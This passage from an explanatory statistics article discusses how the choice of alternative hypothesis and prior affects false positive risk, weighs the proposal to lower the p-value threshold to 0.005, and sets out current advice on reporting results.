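Humps at 2 words do badly, even though the observed gain was 1.88 words, because this prior has very long tails. With its peaks at 2 words, half of its probability lies on gains or losses of more than about 4 words, which fit the data poorly. The horizontal axis shows the most probable size of effect, and a typical size is about twice as large. Authors who publish such a curve should therefore show the prior as well, or use a version with shorter tails.

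Even so, the curve has a clear advantage over a single number. The researcher can't report only the most flattering alternative, and readers can look up the result for the alternative that fits their own view about memory. In this case, the result isn't strong evidence for stimulation at any point on the curve. Colquhoun objects that trying a range of priors is too cumbersome for papers that report many p-values. That is a fair objection to graphing all the tests in a paper with fifty, but if the paper's title depends on one of them, it can include a graph for that test.

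### Would a threshold of 0.005 make the choice less important?

Benjamin and colleagues propose lowering the threshold to 0.005. One way to judge the proposal is by how well it protects a reader whose alternative is badly chosen. The table gives the FPR for results exactly at the old and new thresholds, assuming even prior odds. It also gives the prior probability that would bring the FPR at the new threshold down to 5 per cent.

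| Alternative | FPR, p = 0.05 | FPR, p = 0.005 | Prior probability needed, p = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed effect or its mirror image | 23% | 3.7% | 0.43 |
| Best-fitting bell curve | 32% | 8.3% | 0.63 |
| Bell curve, r = 10 | 60% | 17% | 0.79 |
| Bell curve, r = 31.6 | 82% | 38% | 0.92 |
| Five standard errors, either direction | 97% | 30% | 0.89 |

Three of these alternatives leave the null more probable than not at p = 0.05, but none does at p = 0.005. The stricter threshold therefore prevents the worst disagreements, in which two reasonable people draw opposite conclusions from the same "significant" result. The size of the risk still varies tenfold across the alternatives.

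A strict threshold also gives less protection as samples grow. For the blood pressure drug, with an alternative that has a standard deviation of 6 mmHg, a result of p = 0.005 has an FPR of 8 per cent with 50 patients per group, 37 per cent with 5,000 and 85 per cent with 500,000. A fixed threshold, however strict, cannot replace an alternative when the sample is very large. It also doesn't help enough when a real effect was improbable to begin with, as in the case behind Colquhoun's figure of 24 per cent.

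One argument for a threshold near 0.005 needs neither a lump of prior probability at zero nor a chosen alternative. It starts from a sceptic's prior, a bell curve centred on zero that is just narrow enough to make a significant result unconvincing. If the observed effect would be very surprising under that curve, the sceptic's position is hard to maintain, and Matthews calls the result intrinsically credible. Matthews's version requires the effect to lie outside the sceptic's 95 per cent range, which happens when p is below 0.013. Held's version also allows for the error in the estimate and requires p below 0.0056. Held and colleagues regard this as a principled reason for the proposed threshold. It is somewhat reassuring that two different arguments give nearly the same number, though both start from the conventional 95 per cent.

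Lakens and colleagues argued against the proposal in 2018, saying that researchers should justify a threshold for each study from the consequences of errors, the plausibility of the hypothesis and the sample size. Colquhoun also objects that a stricter threshold would miss many real effects, and he would abandon thresholds and the word "significant" altogether. For a journal that insists on a single threshold, 0.005 protects against false positives better than 0.05. For an author interpreting one result, a justified threshold is better because choosing it requires considering the same things that determine the FPR.

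### Current advice and practice

In 2019 an editorial in *The American Statistician* told researchers to stop using the phrase "statistically significant". But two years later, a task force convened by the president of the American Statistical Association affirmed that p-values are valid when used properly and that thresholds can be appropriate in context. Patra and Jha see a narrow consensus that a threshold is acceptable for making a decision if it is justified, but that a report of evidence should give continuous measures.

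They advise researchers to decide on the claim, the smallest effect of interest, the threshold and any priors before collecting data, and to register the plan. The resulting paper should give the effect with its interval and the exact p-value, and show how far the conclusion depends on the prior. They also warn against using a Bayes factor for a point null to claim that an effect is negligible. In the nationwide reading trial, the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.007 to 0.053 SD, entirely inside the range the district considers too small to matter. The interval answers the practical question, as it did in the blood pressure trial with 2,000 patients per group, and a researcher does not need an FPR for questions of this kind.

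Few researchers have changed their habits. Patra and Jha cite a survey of the biomedical literature up to 2025. In every year since 1998, between 94 and 98 per cent of the papers that reported p-values had at least one of 0.05 or less. In psychology, 96 per cent of ordinary articles reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44 per cent of Registered Reports, which journals accept based on the plan before anyone knows the result. Selective publication and false positives could both contribute to that gap, and either would be a reason to doubt a prior probability based on how often published studies succeed.

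For a single result that matters, the most useful report would give the estimate and its interval first, then the FPR under an alternative fixed in advance, then the range of FPRs under other alternatives that informed readers might hold. The report on the brain stimulation study could read as follows. Stimulation improved recall by 1.88 words more than the sham did (95 per cent interval 0.055 to 3.7, p = 0.043). If an effect was as likely as not beforehand, and real effects have a standard deviation of one to three words in either direction, the probability that stimulation does nothing is between 30 and 36 per cent. A reader would need to have been about 90 per cent sure of an effect beforehand for that probability to fall to 5 per cent.
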